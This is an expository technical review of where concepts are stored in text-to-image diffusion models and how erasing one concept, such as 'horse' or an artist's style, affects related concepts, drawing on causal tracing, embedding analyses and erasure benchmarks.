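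Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the upsampling half. Their locations also depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer, which relates image regions to one another, could restore style but not objects, colour or action, while the cross-attention layer in the middle block could restore only action. Most of the causal layers were self-attention layers or residual blocks, which process image features and do not read the prompt directly.

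These results support Han and colleagues' claim that a concept is not in one place, at least in the U-Net. They also suggest that erasing it there would be hard, because if several layers can each restore the dog, editing one leaves the others intact. But the test may exaggerate how widely the concept is stored. A layer's stored activations come from a run that was already generating a dog, so they contain features of that particular picture as well as any knowledge held in the layer's own weights. Copying them back could restore the dog even if the layer only passed those features along.

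By contrast, Basu and colleagues found a single causal state in the CLIP text encoder for all four kinds of content. It was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject. Restoring any other layer did not bring the content back. Changing the weights of the first layer could remove a style or an object, but changing the later self-attention layers could not.

A single location does not guarantee clean erasure, because it was the same location for a dog, Van Gogh's style and an action. These very different concepts all pass through one set of weights, so an edit to that layer can spare other concepts only if they use different directions within it. Basu and colleagues show examples in which removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact, so at least some selective edits are possible.

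### Restoring layers and withholding the prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on several newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found the single causal state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses one CLIP encoder, but not in SDXL, which combines two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In SDXL's U-Net, about 5 percent of the layers were causal, far fewer than in the earlier models, and in DeepFloyd's U-Net they found no strong causal layers.

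An absence of causal layers means that no single layer is enough to restore a concept. The model may still have the concept, since DeepFloyd can draw a dog well. The researchers therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which works on an intact model. LocoGen gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives a few adjacent ones "a painting" instead. If the style disappears, those few layers were necessary for it.

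In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough to control each kind of content. The pair began at layer 8 for style and at layer 6 for both objects and facts (such as who the US president is). In SDXL, the researchers needed three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers, beginning at layer 15 for objects and layer 45 for style. Five people compared pictures made with and without the change and confirmed its effect in about 93 percent of their judgements.

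Basu and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that cross-attention layers were mostly not causal and the later finding that a few of them control so much can both be correct, because the methods test different things. Tracing tests whether restoring a layer is sufficient to bring a concept back. When one cross-attention layer is restored, all the others still have the corrupted word, and one layer may be too weak to overcome them. LocoGen tests whether layers are necessary for the concept. Withholding the word from the right two layers can still remove a style if the rest cannot supply it alone. A map of a concept's "location" therefore depends on which of these a study tests.

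### Why a location can serve several concepts

Neither test shows that a layer handles only the concept under study. A test for "horse" compares pictures from prompts about horses, so it would give the same result whether the layer handled only horses or every animal the model can draw. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the layer enough to remove the horse, then check whether the model can still draw a donkey.

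LocoGen's results suggest that different concepts share layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, objects and facts depend on the same two layers, and LocoGen describes one location for objects in general rather than one for each object. If this holds for all objects, a horse and a donkey would both depend on those layers.

Basu and colleagues also looked within the layers that control style, ranking their 1,280 neurons by how differently each responded to prompts with and without a particular artist's style. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed much of the style, but the pictures got worse as they switched off more neurons. The researchers suggest that these neurons also carry information about other visual attributes. The ranking would not reveal this, because a neuron can respond differently to Van Gogh's style and still help draw a tree.

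Inferring interference from a shared layer is equally unsafe. Two concepts can use the same layer without interfering with each other if they occupy different directions in its activation space, and the layers in these studies have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If "horse" and "donkey" share a layer, the damage that editing one would do to the other depends on how far their activations overlap within that layer, which causal tracing does not measure.

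### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, combined reading and intervention in three models without a U-Net: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image at each block. For word j and image patch i, the contribution is the length of the vector

Σₕ attnᵢⱼ · vⱼ · W_o

where the sum runs over attention heads h, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In each head, attnᵢⱼ is the weight that the patch gives to the word, vⱼ is the word's value vector and W_o is the head's output matrix. A word can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is small, which makes this a better guide than attention weights alone. They averaged the result over patches, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks.

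The ranking is only a correlation, so they tested it by withholding the concept from the top-ranked blocks. For "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks received "a character walking through a desert" instead, and a vision-language model checked whether Batman still appeared. In SANA, most concepts depended on a narrow set of blocks, while in PixArt-α they were spread across more blocks.

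In FLUX, withholding the prompt from the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX stores knowledge about animals more diffusely. That would make "horse" harder to erase, but part of the difference could come from the test. A neutral prompt about an animal already leads the other blocks towards a body with legs and fur, whereas one about "a character" does far less to lead them towards Batman.

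Even concepts of the same kind differ in how many blocks are involved. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding the artist's name from the four top-ranked blocks removed about 80 percent of the artistic styles tested, but Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. The ranking is not quite optimal. Of all runs of six consecutive blocks, the best reduced similarity to the original style by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks the method chose.

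They did test how erasing one concept affects others, by fine-tuning PixArt-α to forget each of 30 artists, training either all of its blocks or only the top five. Training only five blocks removed the target about as well and did less damage to surrounding concepts. So, at least for artistic styles, choosing where to edit can reduce the damage to neighbouring concepts even though the chosen blocks are not exclusive to the target. Part of the benefit may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which blocks they are in.

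### Attention maps when a prompt names two things

Besides sharing layers and steps, concepts could also overlap in the picture itself. Tang and colleagues introduced DAAM, a simple way to see which regions of a picture a word influences. It takes the word's cross-attention maps from every layer, attention head and step, enlarges them to the size of the picture and adds them up. To get a definite region, it keeps the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction of the highest value, such as 40 percent.

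The regions are reasonably accurate. On 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from ordinary captions, their average overlap with hand-drawn outlines of common objects was 0.65. This shows the maps follow the objects, but not that attention caused the objects to appear where they did.

Tang and colleagues then used 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Half named two members of the same category, and half named unrelated things, such as a cake and a bus. Three people reported which objects they saw in each picture. Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the pictures for related pairs and 61 percent for unrelated ones. The heat maps of related words also overlapped about twice as much, with an average of 0.47 against 0.23 for unrelated words.

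When the two words' attention maps overlapped by 0.4 or less, 72 to 78 percent of the pictures showed both objects, but when they overlapped by 0.6 or more, only 10 to 36 percent did. The overlap may cause the failure or result from it. If the model draws only a zebra, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" can both cover that one animal. But even among the correct pictures, the maps overlapped more for related words than for unrelated ones, so failed pictures cannot explain all of that difference.

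The attention formula suggests a mechanism for this entanglement. *MIFO* (2025) points out that words with related meanings have similar key vectors, so an image region that matches one tends to match the other. Suppose a prompt contains only the words "giraffe", "zebra" and "fridge", and a region scores 4, 3.5 and 0 for them. Softmax would give the words weights of 62, 37 and 1 percent, so the region would receive a mixture of giraffe and zebra features. Without "zebra", "giraffe" would have 98 percent of the weight. The formula does not require a region to attend to only one word, as *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) also notes.

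Newer models allow similar measurements, but their maps are less uniform. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found that maps for individual words match the right image regions in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, although some blocks produce extremely noisy maps. In a transformer that processes text and image together, *Seg4Diff* (2025) found strong alignment between words and regions at layer 9, where different heads attended to different parts of the same object. Individual heads also specialise in different visual concepts, according to work reviewed in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026). Adding up every map, as DAAM does, can hide these differences, so two words with the same total map might depend on different heads.

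*FOCUS* (2025) scores the overlap between the attention maps of the subjects in a prompt, from 0 (fully separate) towards 1 (heavily entangled), and steers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX towards a lower score during generation. This is a better test of cause than comparing finished pictures, because it changes the maps themselves.

All of this concerns two words that compete within one prompt, which Tang and colleagues call entanglement. Neighbour damage is a different problem. After someone erases "horse", a prompt for a donkey usually does not mention a horse, so the two words do not compete for the same region. The attention maps are relevant mainly because their overlap likely comes from similar keys, which also make it hard to edit W_K for one word alone.

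Adjectives also affect more than they should. Across 1,000 ordinary captions, 78 percent of a noun's map lay inside its adjective's map, but only 62 percent of the adjective's map lay inside the noun's. To test whether this affects the picture, Tang and colleagues held all the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout and replaced only the word "rusty" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it turned to wood. Changing a "bumpy" ball to a "smooth" one flattened the hill it was rolling down.

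These interventions show that changing one word can alter objects it does not describe, though there are only a handful of examples and some of the association is sensible, since rusty shovels often lie in rusty sheds. With the attention maps fixed, the change in the image must come from the content that the words supply. Part of it may come from "rusty" itself, whose map covers much of the background. Another part may come from "shed". CLIP reads a prompt from left to right, and the vector for each word also reflects the words before it, so "rusty" could have altered the embedding of "shed" before denoising began.

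## Measurements of text embeddings: overlap before any image exists

The text encoder runs before the first denoising step, so any overlap in its output exists before the image does. "Horse" and "donkey" may have similar vectors even in separate prompts, because of how the encoder learned them. Within a single prompt, the vector for one word may also contain information about another, as may have happened with the rusty shovel and the shed. Similar vectors make it hard to edit "horse" without changing "donkey", and when the prompt's other vectors contain information about the horse, editing the word "horse" can leave that information in place.

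### How CLIP gives related words similar vectors

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into vectors of the same length. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it is trained. Each batch contains N pictures and their N captions. CLIP computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, which fills an N by N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Softmax turns the similarities in each row and each column into probabilities, and the loss falls as the probability of the true pair rises.

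The similarity in question is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but suppose "horse" were (3, 4), "donkey" (4, 3) and "castle" (4, −3). All three have length 5. Horse and donkey have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and horse and castle have one of (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

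CLIP places "a horse in a field" and "a pony in a field" close together because the two captions accompany almost the same pictures. The loss doesn't directly reward closeness between captions, but it pulls each caption's vector toward the vectors of its pictures, which are themselves close to one another. It separates the two captions only when a batch contains both animals and CLIP has to match each picture to its own caption. Batches drawn at random from the web seldom contain such similar pairs.

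Cosine similarity also gives a rough idea of how far an edit spreads. If an edit to W_V responds only to the part of a word's vector along "horse", then with the vectors above it would change the value vector for "donkey" by 96 percent as much as the one for "horse", and would not change the one for "castle".

This training acts directly on only one vector per caption, the one at the end-of-text marker after the last word. It shapes the vectors at other positions only indirectly, but Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at every position. Similarity between whole captions is therefore an imperfect guide to similarity between the individual word vectors that cross-attention uses.

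### Word order and the bag of words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP represents captions roughly as a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order. In one test, with 28,748 cases, CLIP had to match a photograph to either a correct caption or one with the adjectives swapped, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" became a caption about an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Another test swapped the two things in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 56 percent on spatial relations and 61 percent on verbs.

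They also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and asked several models to match the captions with pictures. Most models did only slightly worse than with intact captions. If matching rarely depends on word order, training on matching does little to teach a model word order. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included reordered captions and very similar pictures, its accuracy rose to 71 percent on the adjective test, and from 46 to 86 percent on a test of picking the original caption from among four scrambled versions.

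Later work found that CLIP's text vectors do contain information about order. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first repeated the matching test with artificial scenes of two objects, and CLIP scored between 50 and 56 percent. They then trained a linear classifier on the caption vectors alone to report, for instance, the colour of the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube". On combinations absent from its training data, it was right 99 to 100 percent of the time. This score is slightly less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could still reach 85 percent using text vectors from an encoder deliberately trained to ignore which colour belongs to which object. But a linear transformation of CLIP's text vectors also improved the matching of captions with pictures, so the main failure seems to be in the alignment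 between the text and image encoders.

Wang and colleagues cite bag-of-words behaviour as one reason entanglement in diffusion models is inevitable. The later result weakens that argument because Stable Diffusion never uses CLIP's matching score. It applies its own learned linear maps, W_K and W_V, to the text vectors, and these could in principle extract the same information as the linear classifier. Ignoring word order is also different from confusing related concepts, since a perfect bag of words could still have completely separate entries for "horse" and "donkey".

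### What the other positions in a prompt contain

The text encoder's own attention layers mix information between positions. CLIP processes text from left to right, so in "a jockey at the racetrack" the vector for "racetrack" can contain information about the jockey, but not the reverse. The start marker's vector contains nothing about the prompt because it comes before every word, while the end-of-text marker's vector can contain information from the whole prompt.

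Stable Diffusion always uses 77 positions for a prompt. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, explain that it fills the unused ones with end-of-text markers, so a six-word prompt has one start marker and 70 end-of-text markers. They examined these markers using the prompt "a man without glasses", which usually produces a man with glasses. The glasses remained when they set either the vector for "glasses" or all the end-of-text vectors to zero. Setting both to zero removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture. They illustrate this with a few pictures, and part of the effect may come from the word "man", since many training photographs of men include glasses that their captions do not mention.

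Larger experiments confirm how much the end-of-text vectors matter. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped the end-of-text vectors within each pair in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors, especially in the shapes of objects, but included some details from the other prompt's words. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) replaced every vector except the end-of-text vector with vectors from an empty prompt. The average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL.

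Studies have reached different conclusions about the padding after the first end-of-text marker. Li and colleagues found that the padding vectors were nearly identical and that copying any one of them into the positions of the words produced a picture with similar content. Toker and colleagues found that the padding has effectively no influence on images from Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. Redundancy explains part of the disagreement, because removing a copy does little harm while the original remains. It does not explain why padding alone produced poor pictures in Toker and colleagues' tests, but differences between model versions may. The copies are also less exact in long prompts. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that later padding vectors become less similar to the first end-of-text vector, and do so much faster when the prompt is complex.

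An erasure method that edits text embeddings therefore has to change the end-of-text vectors, which combine the target with everything else in the prompt. Li and colleagues put the target word's vector and all the end-of-text vectors into one matrix and break it down into components, each with a singular value σ that measures its strength. They then replace each σ with

σ̂ = e^(−σ) · σ

This barely changes weak components, reducing 0.1 to 0.09, but almost eliminates strong ones, reducing 5 to 0.03. It relies on the strongest components representing the unwanted object. In Li and colleagues' example, removing the top two removed the glasses. But the end-of-text vectors also share content from the rest of the prompt, and this wanted content sometimes weakened too. They therefore added an optimisation step to protect it.

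FLUX adds a complication because its text vectors keep changing during denoising. Toker and colleagues found that T5's padding contained almost nothing about the prompt when it left the encoder. They then let FLUX denoise normally but hid the words from every attention block, so only the padding could influence the picture. The results had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to pictures from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 for pictures from an empty prompt. Information about the words had moved into the padding after encoding, so editing the vectors for individual words would miss it.

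### How often one word's vector evokes another object

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how often information about one object ends up in the vector for another. They encoded a full prompt, kept only the vectors for one word or phrase, replaced the rest with padding, and generated a picture. They then generated a second picture the same way, with the word or phrase encoded by itself. If another object from the prompt appeared only in the first picture, its information must have come from the surrounding words. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or about 11 percent. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" contained no visible trace of green.

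These figures come from FLUX, whose T5 encoder lets each word draw on the words before and after it, and information moved in both directions about equally often. Kaplan and colleagues report that CLIP puts most of the meaning in its summary vector and little in the vectors for individual words. The 11 percent figure is therefore probably a poor estimate for Stable Diffusion, where more of the mixing happens at the end-of-text position.

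When the mixing does occur, it can change what the model draws. For example, the prompt "A standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" produced a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that had led to this kind of mistake and replaced the vector for the misread phrase with one encoded without the rest of the prompt. Mistakes fell from 94 to 14 percent in one version of FLUX and from 79 to 20 percent in another. Because only the text embedding changed, this is good evidence that the encoder caused most of the mistakes. However, the prompts tested words with two meanings, so the result may not apply to related concepts with separate names, such as "horse" and "donkey".

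### Why a jockey brings a horse

A prompt can also evoke an object that it never names. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that only implied a target, using words that often accompany the target word in web captions. These included jockey, saddle, stable and racetrack for "horse", and moat, turret and drawbridge for "castle". Given these prompts before any erasure, Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew the unnamed target in 96 percent of the pictures for cats, 75.5 percent for horses, 27 percent for dogs and 9.5 percent for castles.

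The low figure for castles may partly reflect the scoring. The classifier had to choose one of 65 labels, which included "fortress", "citadel" and "stronghold", so it could have assigned one of those to a picture of a castle. The labels for dogs likewise included "puppy", "labrador" and "beagle".

CLIP's training is one possible explanation for the horses. Pictures captioned "a jockey at the racetrack" nearly always contain a horse, so the caption's vector has to be close to the vectors of horse images. Wang and colleagues plotted the CLIP embeddings of prompts with and without the word "horse" and found that the two groups lay close together. But the plot reduces each embedding to two numbers, and the prompts in both groups share many context words, which would bring the groups together anyway.

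The denoising network could also have learned the association on its own. It too was trained on captioned pictures, and a network that learns to remove noise from photographs of jockeys will learn to draw horses underneath them, even if the encoder places "jockey" and "horse" far apart. Wang and colleagues' results for dogs fit this possibility. Without any erasure, FLUX drew the unnamed dog in 26.5 percent of pictures, almost the same rate as Stable Diffusion v1.4, although FLUX's main text encoder is T5 rather than CLIP. The comparison covers only one concept, and it cannot rule out a contribution from CLIP, because FLUX also uses a CLIP encoder to summarise the prompt.

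### Comparing CLIP with T5

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether concepts overlap in text space. They define an overlap coefficient, κ, as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. They take a set of prompts that differ only in the concept word, and count a concept as a neighbour if the distance between its average vector and the target's is among the closest quarter for all pairs in the comparison set. They then estimate κ as the proportion of the target's vectors that have a neighbour's vector within the typical distance between two of the target's own.

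In SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine of ten concepts, including horse, donkey, dog and truck, had a κ of 1, and castle had a κ of 0. In FLUX's T5 encoder, all five concepts tested had a κ of 0 at each of the four layers examined.

The estimate was always either 0 or 1 in both encoders, which may make the contrast between them look larger than it is. T5 scored 0 because no concept fell within the cutoff, leaving no neighbours for a target to overlap with. The nearest average vectors were too far away by a factor of 1.6 to 3, but they belonged to related concepts, such as pony for horse and kitten for cat, so T5 does place related words near each other. Castle may have scored 0 in CLIP simply because the other nine concepts were animals and vehicles. CLIP's scores of 1 could also be inflated. If changing the rest of the prompt moves a CLIP vector further than changing "horse" to "donkey", the typical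 distance between two horse prompts will be large enough to include most donkey prompts.

Even if the measurements were exact, they would not show where entanglement begins. In SDXL's denoising network, the measured overlap for the same ten concepts was 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven. Six of the nine concepts with complete overlap in text space therefore had no measured overlap in the denoising network. The network may separate concepts that the encoder places together, or the two measurements may not be comparable, since the researchers averaged the text vectors and the image activations in different ways. The T5 comparison involves even more differences, because FLUX and Stable Diffusion differ in their denoising networks and training data as well as their encoders. Erasing a concept in FLUX also damages its neighbours, despite the zeros measured for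 T5.

Wang and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. A causal test would change only the text embeddings. For example, one could train the same denoising network twice, once with each encoder, and then erase "horse" from both. Kaplan and colleagues did this kind of intervention when they replaced single phrases, but they did not use it to study erasure.

### GrOCE: removing a cluster of related words

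GrOCE, a three-stage method introduced by Han and colleagues, uses the similarity between embeddings to determine what to remove from a prompt.

The first stage builds a graph in which each node is an item from the text encoder's vocabulary. Two nodes i and j are linked if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold τᵢ, and the link has the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−(τᵢ − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))/σ)

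Here σ is a constant that controls how quickly the weight grows with similarity. The threshold is 0.3 plus a tenth of the standard deviation of the similarities between the word and its neighbours. This is meant to raise the threshold where many concepts lie close together, but the adjustment is small. A standard deviation of 0.2 would raise the threshold only to 0.32.

Next, GrOCE finds the words most closely connected to the target. It takes all nodes within two links of the target and simulates heat spreading from it:

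s = exp(−φL) Y

Y is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, L is the graph's normalised Laplacian (a matrix that describes how heat flows along the links), and φ = 3 sets how long the heat flows. The target and the eight nodes with the highest scores form the cluster. The cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". A word's score depends on both its distance from the target and how well connected it is. In a chain of three equally linked words, bear–grizzly–salmon, with "bear" as the target, the scores would be 0.28, 0.35 and 0.23, so "grizzly" would outscore "bear".

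In the final stage, GrOCE compares each word of the prompt with the cluster. For word i, it adds up

αᵢ = Σ exp(−γd) ⟨fᵢ, xⱼ⟩ xⱼ

over the concepts j in the cluster, where fᵢ is the word's embedding, xⱼ is the concept's embedding and d is the number of links between them. With γ = 0.8, a concept one link away counts 45 percent as much as an exact match, and one two links away counts 20 percent. GrOCE deletes the word if the length of αᵢ exceeds 10, then encodes the shortened prompt again. This second encoding avoids the difficulty that Li and colleagues found with "glasses", because the end-of-text vectors never take in the deleted word.

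In the main test, erasing Snoopy lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.6 to 16.9, compared with 20.1 for the two best competing methods. Erasing Van Gogh's style lowered that style's score from 29.0 to 23.3. Preparing to erase ten concepts took 1.73 seconds, while one method that retrains the model took more than two hours. Han and colleagues also show examples of successful erasure in SDXL and FLUX.

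GrOCE's most striking result, a perfect score for preservation, confirms that its filter did not flag the test prompts, but does not show that the method separated Snoopy from related concepts inside the model. The score is based on FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of pictures, here pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu from before and after the erasure. GrOCE's FID was exactly 0, compared with 5 to 9 for the next best method. When a prompt contains no flagged word, GrOCE passes it unchanged to an unchanged model, which produces the same picture from the same starting noise.

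The choice of cluster therefore determines how much damage the method does. When Han and colleagues left out the second stage, the score for Snoopy fell further, to 14.5, but FID for the other concepts rose from 0 to 427. Even with that stage, the method suppresses everything in the cluster. Erasing "monster" also affects prompts about a mummy or a zombie, which Han and colleagues present as a strength. They also fault earlier methods because grizzlies survive the erasure of bears, while Wang and colleagues include "grizzly" among the neighbours that should survive. Whether grizzlies should survive depends on what the person requesting the erasure wants removed, so no measure of similarity can settle the disagreement.

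A prompt-level edit also cannot remove a concept that the prompt implies without naming. If "jockey" and "racetrack" are outside the cluster for "horse", GrOCE leaves the prompt alone and the model will draw horses as often as it did before. A larger cluster could include those words, but then users could no longer ask for a jockey or a racetrack. Han and colleagues' main tests used prompts that name the target, so they do not measure this leakage. The method also has no effect when a user starts from a noisy photograph of a horse and gives a neutral prompt, because the denoising network can still restore the horse.

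## Erasure experiments: how much neighbours suffer

Shared layers, overlapping attention maps and similar embeddings make neighbour damage likely, but most of that evidence comes from unedited models. A more direct test is to erase a concept, give the original model and the edited copy the same prompts, and count how often each draws what the prompt names. If both start from the same random noise, any difference between their pictures must come from the edit.

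This design cannot show how erasing a concept harms its neighbours. If a model stops drawing lynxes after someone erases "cat", the overlap responsible could be in the text embeddings, the cross-attention layers or the late denoising steps. The score for lynxes would fall in each case.

### Similar objects and similar artists

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts chosen for their closeness to one another. Language models suggested most of the concepts, and the researchers removed those that image models consistently failed to draw. The benchmark covers four kinds of relation. Some neighbours look like the target, such as mules, donkeys, llamas and tapirs for horses. Some are artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne for Van Gogh. A third group, called "subset-superset" in the paper, mostly pairs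 members of one category, such as goldfish and guppy. The last group consists of words that go together, such as lock and key.

Each target also has paraphrases, which should be erased with it. Amara and colleagues count grizzlies and polar bears as paraphrases of "bear". This agrees with Han and colleagues but not with Wang and colleagues, who wanted erasing "bear" to leave grizzlies intact.

They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4: ESD, UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and MACE. Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the target back. AdvUnlearn also trains against such prompts, but uses a retain set of ordinary captions to protect image quality. MACE combines a closed-form edit of cross-attention with small add-on modules that reduce attention to the target. They used more than ten prompts per concept and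 generated ten pictures from each prompt. They then classified the pictures with CLIP and counted a picture as a success if CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over ten target objects and fifteen target artists. A good method would have low percentages for the targets and leave the others unchanged.

| Model | Target object | Similar objects | Target artist | Similar artists |
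|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

Four of the five methods lowered the scores of similar objects by about 20 points. UCE lowered them by only 2.3, which is less than the uncertainty the researchers report for either figure, but it also left the target in 42 percent of the pictures. Weak erasure probably explains some of this smaller drop, but it can't explain all of it, because UCE and MACE removed artists about equally well and UCE still did less damage to similar artists. Stronger erasure also doesn't always do more damage. Receler removed objects far more thoroughly than ESD did, yet similar objects scored about 65 percent under both.

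These averages hide large differences between concepts, which the supplement to *Erasing More Than Intended?* lists for some targets. When Receler erased "cat", success fell from 94 to 12 percent for lynxes, from 100 to 27 percent for tigers and from 84 to 15 percent for panthers. Even with UCE, erasing "goat" reduced success for sheep from 99 to 37 percent.

Hot air balloons and houses, the unrelated controls, stayed at 100 percent under every method. This is good evidence that the damage was concentrated among neighbours, but these two concepts are so easy that they would probably not reveal slight general damage. Wang and colleagues found general damage when they erased "horse" with STEREO.

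Locks and keys look quite different, but erasing "lock" lowered success for "key" from 98 percent to 83 percent with UCE and 30 percent with Receler. Captions and photographs often include both, so this damage may come more from association than from appearance. The drop was smaller for other such pairs. For example, erasing "cup" lowered success for "saucer" from 87 percent to between 68 and 80 percent.

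After "cat" is erased, a model may still draw a recognisable tiger but draw it badly. Amara and colleagues measured this with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to pictures with fewer visible distortions. The score for relatives of the cat fell from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 after erasure with UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn. UCE did no better than the other two, although on average it kept neighbours recognisable much more often. Typical faults included misaligned body parts, cropped animals and blurriness.

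People noticed the difference as well. Eleven participants from the researchers' own institution compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived, with one picture from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE, shown in random order. They generally preferred the original's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. They were closer to neutral about which picture matched its label better, so the edited model often produced the right subject but at lower quality. Nine other people judged AdvUnlearn similarly, except that most of them also thought the original's pictures matched the label better.

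### Protecting neighbours can bring the target back

Amara and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by adding neighbours to the retain set, the concepts that the erasure method is meant to preserve. They first erased "cat" with no retain set. The cats disappeared, and pictures of related animals became much worse. Adding unrelated concepts (a house, an elephant and a boat) to the retain set did not prevent the distortions. Next they added the cat's relatives, such as tigers and panthers, one at a time. Pictures of the neighbours improved, though they never reached the original model's quality.

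As more relatives were added, however, prompts for a cat began to produce cats again, at first partially and eventually in full. The only evidence given is sample pictures, without success rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

Simple geometry suggests one reason for it. Take the toy embeddings from earlier, (3, 4) for "horse" and (4, 3) for "donkey", and suppose that an edit adds ΔW to the matrix W_V. To leave "donkey" exactly as it was, ΔW must give zero when multiplied by (4, 3). It can then respond only to the part of a word's vector at right angles to "donkey". For "horse", that part has a length of

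|(3, 4) · (−3, 4)| / 5 = 7/5 = 1.4

out of a total length of 5, or 28 percent. To change the value vector for "horse" as much as an unrestricted edit would, the restricted one has to be about 3.6 times as strong. If it isn't, much of the horse survives. If it is, it does more harm to any other word that lies along the remaining direction.

Protecting a second word with a different direction would rule out every edit in this two-dimensional example. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so protecting more words would narrow the possible edits gradually, and fastest when the protected words are close to the target. Methods that edit other parts of the model may be able to avoid the problem.

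Anchor concepts were no more reliable. Amara and colleagues steered "Van Gogh" towards "Post-Impressionism" and "Grumpy Cat" towards "Internet meme", hoping that a nearby substitute would keep related concepts stable. Pictures of the related concepts were still poor, and the anchors did not consistently improve them.

Erasing more did help in one case, when the researchers erased a target together with its paraphrases, such as "cat" and "kitten". Visually similar concepts then scored an average of 78.3 for freedom from distortions, compared with 71.9 when the researchers erased the target alone and 71.4 when they erased it with an unrelated concept. The experiment does not explain why adding paraphrases reduced the damage. The effect was also uneven. In one series of panthers, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.82 when the researchers added "kitten" to the erasure and fell back to 0.76 when they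 added "tabby".

### Damage increases with closeness

While EraseBench sorts concepts into related and unrelated, SEE, the benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, treats closeness as a matter of degree. It describes 79 everyday objects with up to three attributes each (size, colour and material). Each attribute has three values and can also be absent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt from the original and edited versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the same random seeds.

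The study tested UCE, MACE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, along with RECE, another closed-form method, and SPM, which trains a small adapter. Erasing "car" should remove every kind of car and preserve everything else. The original model drew the concepts that should be preserved about 92 percent of the time. After erasure, this fell to 65–68 percent for UCE, depending on the judge, and to 53–60 percent for the other five methods. Repeating the test with four of the methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 gave almost the same results. The study also found that the erased concept often still appeared when prompts described it more specifically or less directly.

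The researchers measured a concept's closeness to the target by the cosine similarity of their CLIP text embeddings, and also by the number of attributes one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the target's description into the other concept's. By either measure, accuracy was lower on preserved concepts that were closer to the target.

Some examples suggest that erasing one concept can disturb another merely because they share a word. Models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair, which is also furniture. But models also failed to draw a green handbag after "green broccoli" was erased. Broccoli and handbags have little in common apart from the colour in the prompts, so the edits may have altered how the models respond to "green".

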